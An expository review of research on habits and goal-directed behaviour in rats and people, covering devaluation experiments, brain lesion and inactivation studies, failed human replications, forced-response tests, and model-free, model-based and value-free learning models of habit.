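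After surgery, each rat learned to press a lever in one box for pellets or sugar solution, mostly in 15 half-hour sessions on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. It then trained for up to five more days on a ratio schedule. On those days it also worked in a second, very different box, where another lever earned the other food. In total, it earned about 500 rewards in the first box and 50 in the second. The rat then had free access to one of the foods for an hour, before being tested for 15 minutes in each box without reward. Two days later, the researchers repeated the procedure with the other food.

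| Rats | Lever with about 50 rewards | Lever with about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | Pressed less for the devalued food | No reliable difference |
| Prelimbic lesion | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Infralimbic lesion | Pressed less for the devalued food | Pressed less for the devalued food |

Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to each region disrupts a different kind of control. General impairment can't explain it, because all three groups learned to press equally fast and refused the food they had just filled up on. They also visited the food cup less after filling up on the food it usually delivered, even in the box where devaluation didn't reduce their pressing.

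The design is flawed as a study of overtraining because the rats had worked on an interval schedule only for the overtrained lever. The schedule might therefore explain part of the difference between the two levers in the rats without lesions, but it can't explain the differences between the groups, which all had the same training.

The prelimbic result could mean that the rats never learned what the lever produced, or that they learned it and couldn't use it. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) separated the two by switching the region off temporarily (*Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*). They concluded that rats need it only while they are acquiring the action, so the prelimbic lesions probably prevented learning. The infralimbic result is also ambiguous. Those lesions came before training, so the rats may never have formed a habit. Their sensitivity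 therefore doesn't show what an ordinary rat still knows once it has one.

### The striatum

A similar division exists in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that takes part in learning and selecting movements. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged its upper outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, in some rats. They trained rats with and without lesions to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the sucrose. The aversion reduced sucrose intake by a similar amount in both groups, but it reduced pressing in the extinction test only in the rats with lesions.

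In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues added rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, which is closer to the middle of the brain. These rats kept pressing after devaluation, as the rats without lesions did. So not all damage to the striatum prevents habits. But the result provides little evidence about what the dorsomedial part does, because the training had already made even the undamaged rats habitual, leaving no goal-directed control for the damage to remove.

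*Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy in the dual-solution plus-maze task* provides better evidence. Animals learned to find food in a cross-shaped maze, either by always making the same turn or by heading for the same place. Researchers had usually regarded the fixed turn as an S-R habit, but the devaluation test showed that it began as a goal-directed action and became habitual with practice. Deactivating the dorsomedial striatum with botulinum toxin made the turn insensitive to devaluation, as practice did. Deactivating the dorsolateral striatum abolished the effect of practice.

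### Switching a region off after training

To find out what a habitual rat still knows, an experimenter has to let the habit form in an intact brain and interfere afterwards. In a companion study to their lesion experiment, Coutureau and Killcross (2003) overtrained rats, then used a drug to inactivate the infralimbic cortex only during the test. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Pressing the lever produced nothing during the test, so they couldn't have relearned its outcome then.

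Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2006) found a related result in the dorsolateral striatum. In *Inactivation of dorsolateral striatum enhances sensitivity to changes in the action–outcome contingency*, rats pressed for sucrose on interval schedules for ten days, until they pressed fast and steadily. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that each press delayed the sucrose. Inactivating the dorsolateral striatum made the rats more sensitive to this change. This is weaker evidence for a preserved memory, because the rats had to learn the new rule while the region was inactive. It may show only that habits interfere with new learning.

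Smith, Virkud and colleagues (2012) used light to silence suitably modified brain cells for a few seconds at a time, whereas drugs take minutes to work and hours to wear off. MIT's *How the brain controls our habits* describes the experiment. Rats ran a T-shaped maze in which a tone signalled whether to turn towards chocolate milk or sugar water. After long training, the researchers made the chocolate milk unpleasant by pairing it with illness, but the rats still ran to it when they heard its tone. When the researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex during the runs, the rats stopped doing this. According to the paper's abstract, which Stanford Health Care reproduces, that took two trials on average, or about six seconds of silencing. The silencing didn't change the rats' general ability to run the maze or their motivation to drink the rewards.

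Over the following weeks, the rats formed a new habit of running to the sugar water whichever tone they heard. The researchers then silenced the infralimbic cortex again. This time the rats lost the new habit and returned to the old one, running to the chocolate milk when they heard its tone.

In the second half of this experiment, silencing the infralimbic cortex brought back an older habit. That habit had evidently survived weeks of disuse, just as knowledge of the outcome had survived overtraining. This result is hard to fit with the usual description of the infralimbic cortex as the region that lets habits override goals. If silencing it simply returned control to the rats' knowledge of the outcome, they should have kept avoiding the chocolate milk.

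Bouton reviews work by his group (Shipman and colleagues, 2018) in which inactivating the infralimbic cortex reduced an extensively trained response but not a moderately trained one, and inactivating the prelimbic cortex did the reverse. Devaluation reduced both responses, so neither was a habit, even though the pattern resembles the usual dissociation between habitual and goal-directed control. The infralimbic cortex may matter for any response with a long training history, habitual or not.

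In *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, Broomer trained rats so that the same response was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed response into a habit, the opposite of the usual effect. It had no effect in rats with minimal training in a single setting. Broomer suggests that a rat needs this region to switch between two conflicting things it has learned. That would explain both his result and the return of the old maze habit, but it is unclear from the proposal which kind of control would remain when the region is inactivated.

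The timing of infralimbic activity may matter too. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, recorded from the infralimbic cortex of mice on two schedules, one chosen to produce habits and the other goal-directed actions. Activity there reflected the outcome of a press only when the mice were goal-directed. Silencing the region just at the moment of pressing made habitual mice sensitive again to a change in the link between pressing and reward.

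The exact role of the infralimbic cortex is therefore unsettled. The same recovery can happen without any interference with the brain, so the evidence that overtrained animals still know about the outcome doesn't depend on what that role is.

### Unexpected food

Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, tested the attention explanation of habits. If this explanation is right, a surprise should bring the animal's attention back to the response and so restore goal-directed control.

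The experimenters gave rats extensive lever-press training on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, with grain pellets for some rats and sucrose pellets for others. Half of the rats then had one session in which the lever produced the other kind of pellet, while the rest had another ordinary session. Finally, the experimenters paired the original pellets with lithium to create an aversion and tested the rats without reward. The aversion had no effect on pressing in the rats that had not experienced the switch, so their pressing was habitual. Among the rats that had experienced it, those with the aversion pressed less.

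The surprise session could not have retaught the rats that the lever produced the old pellets, because it delivered only new ones. The devaluation concerned the old pellets, so to press less, a rat had to remember that the lever had delivered them before the surprise.

Another experiment in the same paper is more striking because the surprise had nothing to do with the lever. After the rats had formed a habit, some acquired an aversion to the pellets they had worked for. Just before the test, some rats with the aversion and some without it received a different kind of pellet in their home cages for 30 minutes. The aversion reduced pressing in these rats, but not in rats that went straight to the test. Differences in hunger can't explain this, because the rats with and without the aversion had both just eaten.

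The group had come across a similar effect by accident in the 2018 inactivation study, where the extensively trained response was goal-directed although everyone expected a habit. Trask, Shipman and colleagues (2020) set out to find why. Towards the end of training, the rats in the 2018 study had also had sessions in a second box, where they earned food with a new response. Without these extra sessions, the same training produced a habit. Placing the rats in the second box without food didn't restore goal-directed control, but rewarding a second response there did. According to Bouton, free food in the second box was enough.

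### A problem for satiety tests

These results fit Watson and colleagues' suggestion that the change from hungry to full can by itself restore goal-directed control. Every animal in a satiety test has just eaten a large meal, so the test may remove the habit it is meant to detect. The experimenter would then see a devaluation effect and conclude that the training had never produced a habit.

This makes sensitivity to devaluation harder to interpret than insensitivity. An animal that ignores devaluation even after a meal has a habit that survived the meal, but an overtrained animal that responds to devaluation after a meal may have been habitual an hour earlier. Iguchi and colleagues used satiety tests on their rats, which became sensitive only after 16 sessions, so the feeding might explain some of that sensitivity. It can't explain all of it, because the same kind of meal did not make the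 rats sensitive after two or eight sessions.

Satiety tests do sometimes detect habits, as they did in the rats without lesions in the 2003 study and in the overtrained head-fixed mice. Perhaps a meal restores goal-directed control only if it surprises the animal. If so, giving animals a few such meals during training should reduce the problem. The method also seems to give inconsistent results. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats were habitual by the fifth session in one experiment but still sensitive to devaluation at that stage in the next, and the researchers suspected that satiety was the cause.

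### Is the knowledge erased or overridden?

A change of surroundings can also bring goal-directed control back. In experiments that Bouton reviews, he and Steinfeld trained rats briefly in one box and then extensively in another. They gave the rats an aversion to the food in every test box, so that the aversion wouldn't depend on the place. Pressing was habitual in the second box but goal-directed in the first and in a third, where the rats had never pressed before.

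Bouton compares this with extinction. A rat that stops pressing when food stops coming will often start again in a different box, so it has not forgotten the original learning. Extinction suppresses that learning mainly in the place where the food stopped. He thinks habits work in much the same way, with the S-R association suppressing the R-O association where the habit formed but leaving it available elsewhere. Unexpected food might work by making the situation seem different or by restoring attention to the response, but the experiments don't show which.

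On this point he disagrees with Perez and Dickinson's theory, which, as he reads it, assumes that learning a habit erases knowledge of the action's outcome. Their theory can explain the recoveries in Nelson's experiments, because a changed schedule or reward might let the rat experience a correlation between pressing and food again. The effect of the irrelevant meal is much harder to explain this way, because the rats ate it in their home cages, away from any lever, and then went into a test without food, so they had no new correlation to experience.

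The evidence for coexistence therefore seems strong, at least for rats and for amounts of training typical of laboratories. It does not show that knowledge of the outcome would survive years of repetition. Most of the studies with unexpected food and new surroundings also come from a single research group, though they agree with the inactivation studies from other laboratories. An animal that stops adjusting to the value of an outcome may still have everything it needs to do so. A failed devaluation test shows only which kind of control governed the response at the time and place of the test.

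## Whether overtraining produces habits in people

Experiments have not reliably shown that overtraining produces habits in people, though habits seem common in everyday life. One small experiment found that people became insensitive to devaluation after three days of practice. Larger experiments with the same task have since failed to reproduce the result, and researchers disagree about why. Better evidence for human habits comes from experiments that give people very little time to respond.

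### One day of training against three

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) adapted the rat experiment for people in a brain scanner. The 32 participants had fasted for at least six hours. They saw abstract patterns on a screen, one at a time, with a diagram showing which button to press. Pressing the button earned M&Ms for one pattern and corn chips for another, while a third pattern meant rest. Participants could press as often as they liked, and food became available on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds. A rewarded press brought up a picture of the food, and after the session participants ate what they had earned.

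Half of them trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day. The others had four such sessions a day for three days, six times as much training. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test. The one-day group pressed less for the food it had filled up on, but the three-day group pressed about equally for both. This difference in the effect of devaluation was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Both groups' liking for the food had dropped by similar amounts, so a difference in appetite doesn't seem to explain the result.

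The scans fitted this picture. Over the three days, the patterns produced a growing response at the back of the right putamen, a part of the striatum that probably corresponds to the dorsolateral striatum in rats. But the analysis included only 16 people in one group and 15 in the other, after the researchers excluded one participant with extreme scores. (Including that person didn't change the conclusions.)

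### Attempts to repeat the result

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments that looked for an effect of extended training. In two of them, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or the other, or an unpleasant noise in one ear or the other. The researchers then removed one of the threats, by disconnecting the electrodes on that wrist or taking away the earpiece, and checked whether people still pressed the pedal for it. In another experiment, people learned which key earned a fictitious coin for each of four symbols. They then saw the symbols in rapid succession and had to hold back whenever the coin had lost its value. The remaining two experiments repeated the snack task outside a scanner, in New York and Amsterdam.

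The last column of the table gives a Bayes factor, which here is the probability of the results if extra training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation, divided by their probability if it does. At a value of 4, the results are four times as likely if extra training makes no difference. A value near 1 favours neither assumption.

| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
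|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per symbol, in the same people | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 |

The two avoidance experiments were inconclusive. In the one that used noise, devaluation affected people who had 48 trials differently from people who had 4 (p = 0.028), but people who had 96 trials didn't differ reliably from either group. A habit that grows with practice should not produce that pattern. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also reports no effect of a fivefold increase in avoidance training, though all the training took place in one session.

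The other three experiments gave moderate evidence that extra training had no effect, even though the three-day groups practised more. In New York, they averaged about 8,600 presses, compared with 1,900 in the one-day group. In all five experiments, people responded less for rewards that had lost their value, but they didn't stop completely.

In the original 2009 experiment, participants heard only on the first day that they needn't keep pressing if they no longer wanted the food. The one-day group therefore heard this on the day of the test, and the three-day group heard it two days before. In the New York and Amsterdam experiments, de Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect that this difference is minor, but the original one-day group may have been more sensitive because it had just heard the instruction.

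Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, ran the snack task in four laboratories with more than 300 people, again outside a scanner. They registered their analysis plan in advance, and all three original researchers took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable difference between short and long training. When the team combined these results with those of the earlier snack experiments, devaluation had an average effect of 0.54 standard deviations after short training and 0.41 after long training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

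The scanner itself remained a possible explanation, because it is noisy and stressful and might weaken deliberate control. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, therefore tested 123 people on the same task in a scanner, about four times the original number. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. They too found no effect of training duration, and no changes in the putamen that correlated with how habitual individuals were. They gave the instructions at the start of the first day, as in the 2009 study, so the lack of a training effect also counts against the idea that the timing of the instructions produced the original result.

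More than 500 people have taken part in these repetitions of the snack task. The 2009 finding was probably due to chance, or else it depended on a detail that nobody has identified.

### Could one day be enough to form a habit?

Finding no difference between one day of training and three could mean that neither group had formed a habit, or that both had. Pool and colleagues suspected that many people in both groups had, because there was a split among participants that the averages didn't show. According to Watson and colleagues' summary, about a third of the participants pressed less for the devalued food, and the other two thirds pressed about equally for both foods. If one day had already made most people habitual, two more days could add little. Gera and colleagues found a similar split and drew a similar conclusion.

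Pool and colleagues also found that the effect of training seemed to depend on stress. People who scored low on the emotional side of stress, such as worry, appeared goal-directed after short training and habitual after long training, while those who scored high appeared habitual after both. This would explain why the overall comparison showed no effect of training, but the researchers found the pattern while exploring the data and had not predicted it.

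Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt that these people had habits. Even if one day could produce a habit, they argue, three days should produce a stronger one, and a good test should detect the difference. They also think many participants still wanted the food. Someone who has eaten enough M&Ms for now may be happy to earn more for later, especially since they don't have to eat any. Others may have stopped eating early to avoid looking greedy, or kept pressing because they were bored or thought the experimenter wanted a high score. All of these people would look habitual in the test even though they were acting on a goal.

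To test this, researchers replaced the food with money. In Málaga, 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added to a payment of up to €15. Fifty-five students trained for one day, and 52 trained for three days and completed six times as many blocks. A message then announced a crisis in which one of the two items would reduce their earnings from then on, so students had no reason to stockpile it.

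Both groups pressed much less for the item that now cost money, and the amount of training made no reliable difference (p = 0.17). The researchers had predicted a single goal-directed group, but the analysis again divided people into two. This time, 71 of the 107 were clearly sensitive to the change, and most of the other 36 were somewhat sensitive. Some of those 36 never pressed for the devalued item during the test. They were placed in the less sensitive group only because they had pressed so little during training that their rate could hardly fall.

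Sensitivity was also more common after long training (40 of 52 people were in the clearly sensitive group) than after short training (31 of 55; p = 0.041). This is some evidence against the view that one day had already produced habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that people with more practice knew the task better and that the message confused them less. Their questionnaires showed no effect of stress.

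They then reanalyzed the data from the two earlier studies. In both, people whose liking for the devalued food had dropped more, relative to the other food, also changed their pressing more. The correlation was 0.20 in the multi-laboratory data and 0.28 in the scanner data, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the equivalent figure in the money experiment was 0.32. A drop in hunger didn't predict the change in pressing in either earlier study.

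These correlations support the idea that some apparently habitual people still wanted the food, but the correlations are weak. Liking accounts for only about 4 to 10% of the variation in how much people adjusted. A single rating is a crude measure of what someone wants, so the true correlation may be stronger, but the reanalysis can't show that most of the insensitive people were pursuing the food.

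The money experiment is more persuasive, but it changed both the reward and how people learned of its new value, which was from a message instead of by eating too much of it. A message might prompt people to think about what they are doing. The researchers acknowledge that a comparison group with the original satiety procedure would have helped. Failed devaluation still seems the better explanation for much of the insensitivity in the snack task, mainly because the alternative can't easily explain why more training went with more sensitivity.

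The snack task may also be a poor way to produce habits. It has two responses for two foods, and rats that divide their time between two levers often stay goal-directed. De Wit and colleagues point out that the task switches between the two buttons throughout training, whereas the classic rat experiments used one response and one reward.

### Forcing a quick response

People in all the snack experiments responded at their own pace, so even if practice had created an S-R association, they would have had time to notice the urge to press and decide against it. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility by controlling how long people had to prepare each response.

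The participants learned the correct response to each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four consecutive days. The researchers then changed the correct response to two of the stimuli. In a forced-response test, people must respond at a set moment, and the time between the stimulus and that moment varies. A habitual error is giving the old response to a stimulus whose correct response has changed.

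People with four days of practice made more habitual errors than people with one session when they had only about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025). With more time, the amount of training made no difference.

This is stronger evidence for a habit than continued pressing in a devaluation test. The same people gave the right answer when they had longer, so they knew the new rule and were trying to follow it. Time pressure doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the briefly trained group had to respond just as fast. The evidence is also an increase in a particular error, whereas a devaluation test infers a habit from the lack of an effect.

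Other experiments have found similar patterns. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned responses, and overtraining biased them towards the more practised set. The bias appeared when they responded after about half a second to a second, and had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. Molinero and colleagues also describe an outcome devaluation experiment by Luque and colleagues (2020). After three days of training, people could still choose the right response. But when they had at most half a second to respond, changing to it slowed them down more if they had practised the old response extensively. This extra delay disappeared when they had four seconds.

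A time limit doesn't always reveal a habit. At the end of the Amsterdam snack experiment, de Wit and colleagues showed each pattern for only 0.8 seconds and asked people to respond only for the snack they preferred. On average, people pressed for that snack about 22 times out of 27 and for the other about three times, with no difference between one and three days of training. This may be because 0.8 seconds is long enough to stop a habitual response.

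Many human experiments may also have failed to find habits after overtraining because participants only had to withhold a response. Du and Haith (2025), whose work Vázquez-Millán and colleagues discuss, found that choosing which response to make becomes habitual more readily than starting a response. Hardwick's participants had to replace one movement with another, whereas people in a typical devaluation test can do nothing. But a test that only requires withholding a response doesn't always hide habits, because overtrained rats often keep pressing a lever when they only need to stop.

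### When responding costs rewards

Molinero and colleagues used contingency degradation instead of devaluation, which avoids the question of whether people still want the reward. They ran three preregistered experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 students.

The students saw a shape on the screen and could respond once a second to earn coins. During training, a response earned coins with probability 0.6, and doing nothing earned none. Over three days, each student had 24 two-minute training blocks with one shape and six with another. In the test, a response still earned coins with probability 0.6, but doing nothing now earned them with probability 0.9. Responding lowered the chance of a reward by 0.3, so a goal-directed person should have stopped.

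In the first experiment, the students responded in about 90% of the available seconds at the end of training and in fewer than 40% during the test. The drop was about the same for both shapes, and extra training had no reliable effect in the other two experiments either. When the researchers looked only at each student's first test block in the first experiment, they saw weak evidence that students responded more persistently to the overtrained shape (p = 0.062). They planned the largest experiment around that comparison and found no reliable difference (p = 0.38).

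Some students did keep responding, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that their responses produced the coins, so they were probably acting on a mistaken belief and not out of habit. The task also shares a weakness with the snack task, because people could respond at their own pace and the right choice was to respond less.

### Practice and deliberate control

These results make sense if practice strengthens an S-R association in people and that association can be overridden by deliberate control when people have time. On this view, the slow tests showed no effect of training because they measured whether people could control the response, and most healthy people could.

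Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel driven to repeat thoughts or actions, offers some support. In a study that de Wit and colleagues describe, patients and healthy people performed equally well on the shock-avoidance task after three trials per signal. After another 30, the patients made more responses to avoid a shock that could no longer happen. Both groups may have formed similar S-R associations, but the patients may have been less able to overrule them. In another study, patients who did worse on a devaluation test tended to know less about what each response produced, but their performance wasn't related to how well they knew which response went with which stimulus. Their difficulty may therefore lie more in weak goal-directed control than in strong habits.

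Laboratory training may also be too short to produce habits that people can't easily overrule. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* adds that laboratories pack practice into a few dense sessions in an unfamiliar place, whereas everyday habits build up over weeks or months in familiar surroundings. Training people on their phones may help, although Molinero and colleagues think researchers still need to show that such methods measure habits reliably. They also note that in Hardwick's task, extending practice from a few days to several weeks didn't markedly increase habitual errors. More repetition may therefore not be enough to make a habit hard to overrule.

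Rats that have formed a habit can still retain knowledge of the outcome and use it again after a surprise. The forced-response results suggest that the reverse can happen in people, with a practised response persisting while behaviour is goal-directed and appearing only when they have too little time to stop it.

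## Model-free and model-based learning, and how control passes between them

If an animal can have both a practised response and knowledge of its outcome, a theory of habits has to specify what the animal stores for each kind of control and what determines which kind governs a given action. Most current theories start from two reinforcement learning algorithms. Model-free learning stores a value for each action, built up from the rewards that followed it. Model-based learning stores knowledge of what leads to what, and uses it to calculate an action's value when the animal has to choose.

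### Two ways to value an action

In both algorithms, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. A state is the situation the animal is in, such as standing in the box with an empty food cup. The value includes all the reward the animal can expect from then on, which matters because a lever press brings no reward until the rat goes to the cup and eats.

A model-free learner updates its stored values by temporal-difference learning. After each action, it calculates a reward prediction error, δ:

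δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward that the action has just produced and s′ is the state it led to. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action available in that new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if the action turned out better than its stored value predicted, and negative if it turned out worse. The learner then corrects the stored value by a fraction α of the error, called the learning rate:

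Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

Many neuroscientists think that short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carry this error signal. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls this way of storing values "caching", because the learner keeps the result instead of working it out again.

A model-based learner stores two other things. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s) is what a final state, such as having eaten the food, is currently worth. The value of a final state is simply R(s). For any earlier state, Daw and colleagues use

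Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all the states that might come next. The learner multiplies the probability of each one by the value of the best action there, and adds up the results. To find those values it repeats the calculation one step further on, until it reaches the final states. This is also known as tree search, because the possible futures branch at every step.

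### A lever press in numbers

Daw and colleagues simulated a simple version of the lever task. At any point, the rat can press the lever or go to the food cup. If it presses and then goes to the cup, it eats a pellet worth 1. Any other order ends the trial with nothing.

Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let all the stored values start at 0. On the first trial, the model-free value of pressing stays at 0, because the press leads to a state still worth 0. The rat then eats the pellet, and the value of going to the full cup rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the press leads to a state worth 0.5, so the value of pressing rises to 0.25. After many trials, both values are close to 1.

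The model-based learner calculates the same values. Once it has learned that each step follows with probability 1, it values going to the full cup at 1 × 1 = 1 and pressing at 1 × 1 = 1.

Now the experimenter makes the food worthless while the rat is away from the lever, so R for the final state drops from 1 to 0. At the next choice, the model-based calculation gives 1 × 0 = 0 for both going to the cup and pressing. The stored value of pressing is still 1, because the rat hasn't pressed since the change and no prediction error has updated it. In an extinction test, the stored value will fall as presses go unrewarded, but it will fall just as fast in a control rat that still likes the food.

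Even if presses earned the worthless food again, the stored value would take a while to catch up:

| | Stored value of pressing | Value from looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 1 |
| After devaluation, before any press | 1 | 0 |
| After one press and pellet | 1 | 0 |
| After two | 0.75 | 0 |
| After three | 0.5 | 0 |
| After four | 0.31 | 0 |

The first press doesn't change the value of pressing because the stored value of going to the cup is still 1. That stored value falls only when the rat eats, and the value of pressing starts to fall on the next trial.

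Knowing that the food is now bad wouldn't help a model-free learner. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, point out that a stored value is a total, so the learner can't pick out the part that needs changing.

### Choosing the more certain estimate

If the brain runs both algorithms, they will sometimes produce different estimates of an action's value. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain then uses whichever estimate is more certain. In their model, each system has a probability distribution over the value of each action. The mean is the system's estimate, and the variance is its uncertainty. For each action, the model uses the estimate with the smaller variance. It then chooses an action at random, with higher probability for actions of higher value.

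Uncertainty here means not knowing the true chance of reward. A lever that gives a reward on half of all presses is risky, but a rat that has learned that the chance is one half is certain of the lever's value.

In the simulations, both systems start out equally uncertain, but the model-based one improves faster. It can evaluate a press as soon as it learns that the cup contains food afterward. In the model-free system, value moves back only one step at a time, which is why the first pellet in the example above did not change the value of pressing. Early in training, therefore, the model-based estimate is more certain and the animal is sensitive to devaluation.

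With more training, both kinds of uncertainty shrink, but neither disappears, because the systems gradually discount old experience to allow for changes in the world, which limits the data they can use. The model-based system also makes errors that training doesn't remove. Searching a large tree completely takes too much time and memory, so the brain presumably relies on approximations. Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Reading out a stored value takes almost no computation and so adds almost no noise. For the lever press, two steps from the food, the stored value eventually becomes the more certain estimate, and the simulated animal stops responding to devaluation.

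The same reasoning predicts two exceptions. Going to the food cup is only one step from the food, so evaluating it adds less noise, and it should stay goal-directed after long training. An animal with two actions that earn different foods has less recent experience of each action. Scarce data harm the model-free system more, so both actions should also stay goal-directed. The second prediction matches several two-lever experiments. The evidence for the first is weaker. In the lesion study by Killcross and Coutureau, devaluation reduced visits to the cup after long training, but Daw and colleagues note that the effect was significant only when they pooled the three groups of rats.

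Drummond and Niv give another example, in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When trained hungry and tested full, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. That fits the theory, but it also fits the older explanation that rats must first taste the food again. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the model-based system more certain of what the food is worth, which lets that system win the competition. If so, rats with a damaged habit system shouldn't need to taste the food again, but the older explanation predicts that they would still need to.

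A strength of this theory is that habits need no special justification, because both systems pursue the same rewards and the brain uses each where it is likely to be more accurate. But without the noise, the model-based system would keep its advantage no matter how long training lasted, because it makes better use of the same experience. Daw and colleagues assumed this noise and didn't derive its size from measurements in rats. The theory also predicts that sensitivity to devaluation is greatest early in training, which doesn't fit the rats that became sensitive only after 16 sessions.

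### The cost of thinking

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) also objected that practice never makes the animal faster in the model by Daw and colleagues, because both systems work out their estimates before every choice. Yet rats hesitate less at choice points as they gain experience, which suggests that they deliberate less.

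Keramati and colleagues therefore made time the deciding factor. Their model always has stored values to hand, and it looks ahead only if the likely gain is worth the delay. Knowing the exact value of an action helps only if it changes the choice. This can happen in two ways: the action that seemed best may turn out worse than the runner-up, or an action that seemed inferior may turn out to be the best. The model multiplies the size of each possible improvement by its probability and adds these up to get the value of perfect information, or VPI. If R̄ is the average reward the animal has been earning per second and τ is the time it takes to look ahead, the model deliberates when

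VPI > R̄ τ

Suppose a rat's stored value for pressing is 0.6 and its stored value for the next best action is 0.5, but there is a one in ten chance that pressing is worth only 0.2. Finding that out would let the rat switch and gain 0.3, so looking ahead is worth 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 on average. If looking ahead takes one second, the rat should do it when it has been earning 0.02 a second, but should press immediately when it has been earning 0.04.

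Training makes the stored values more precise and moves them further apart, so new information becomes less and less likely to change the choice. In the simulations, deliberation stopped after about 100 trials. Devaluing the food after 40 trials immediately made the simulated animals no more likely to press than to do the alternative. After 240 trials, devaluation had little immediate effect, but the habit didn't last through the whole extinction test. As rewards stopped coming, the average reward fell, so the animals gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate, and they began deliberating again. If the theory is right, real overtrained rats should become sensitive to devaluation late in a long extinction test.

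The model also explains some human reaction times. People respond more slowly while working out a rule than once they know it, and they slow down again when the rule reverses. They also take longer to choose when there are more options, but this effect disappears with practice. The fit is only approximate, because reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options, while the model predicts linear growth.

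With two levers, the theories make different predictions. On the time-cost theory, what matters is whether the levers are about equally good. If they are, the stored values overlap, more information could always change the choice, and the animal keeps deliberating. If one lever is much better, the animal can learn to prefer it without knowing its exact value. Keramati and colleagues compared these predictions with those of Daw's theory and of Dickinson's rate-correlation theory, for animals that have trained for a long time and can choose freely between the levers:

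| Training | Rate correlation | Uncertainty | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, one food much better | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

Experiments had confirmed the predictions in the first and third rows by 2011. Keramati and colleagues knew of no tests of the other two, which are the only ones that can distinguish between the theories.

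The time-cost rule also implies that high rates of reward should favour habits, because the animal then forgoes more reward for each second it spends thinking. The results from Hu's longest-trained rats fit this prediction, but those from Garr's moderately trained rats go against it.

Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also has a weakness at the very start of learning, because it assumes that looking ahead gives perfect information even when the animal knows nothing yet and would do better to explore. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* argues that the rule makes the switch from slow to fast responses too abrupt, and that evidence for a separate arbitrator in the brain is still limited.

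### Habits that store no values

Both theories assume that a habit is a stored value that has come to control the response. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits may not involve values at all. On their view, an animal forms a habit just by repeating an action in the same situation, whatever follows. If H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in state s, the update after each choice has the form

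H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (c − H(s, a))

where c is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the others, and α is again a learning rate. Reward doesn't appear anywhere in this rule. With a learning rate of 0.1, a habit that starts at 0 reaches 0.1 after one repetition, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after twenty.

A system like this can't discover which actions are worth taking. It needs a goal-directed system to choose well often enough for those choices to become habits. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* with a simulation in which one action earns a reward half the time and another never does. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon prefers the newly rewarded action, but the habit system keeps favouring the old one until the agent has chosen the new one consistently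 for some time.

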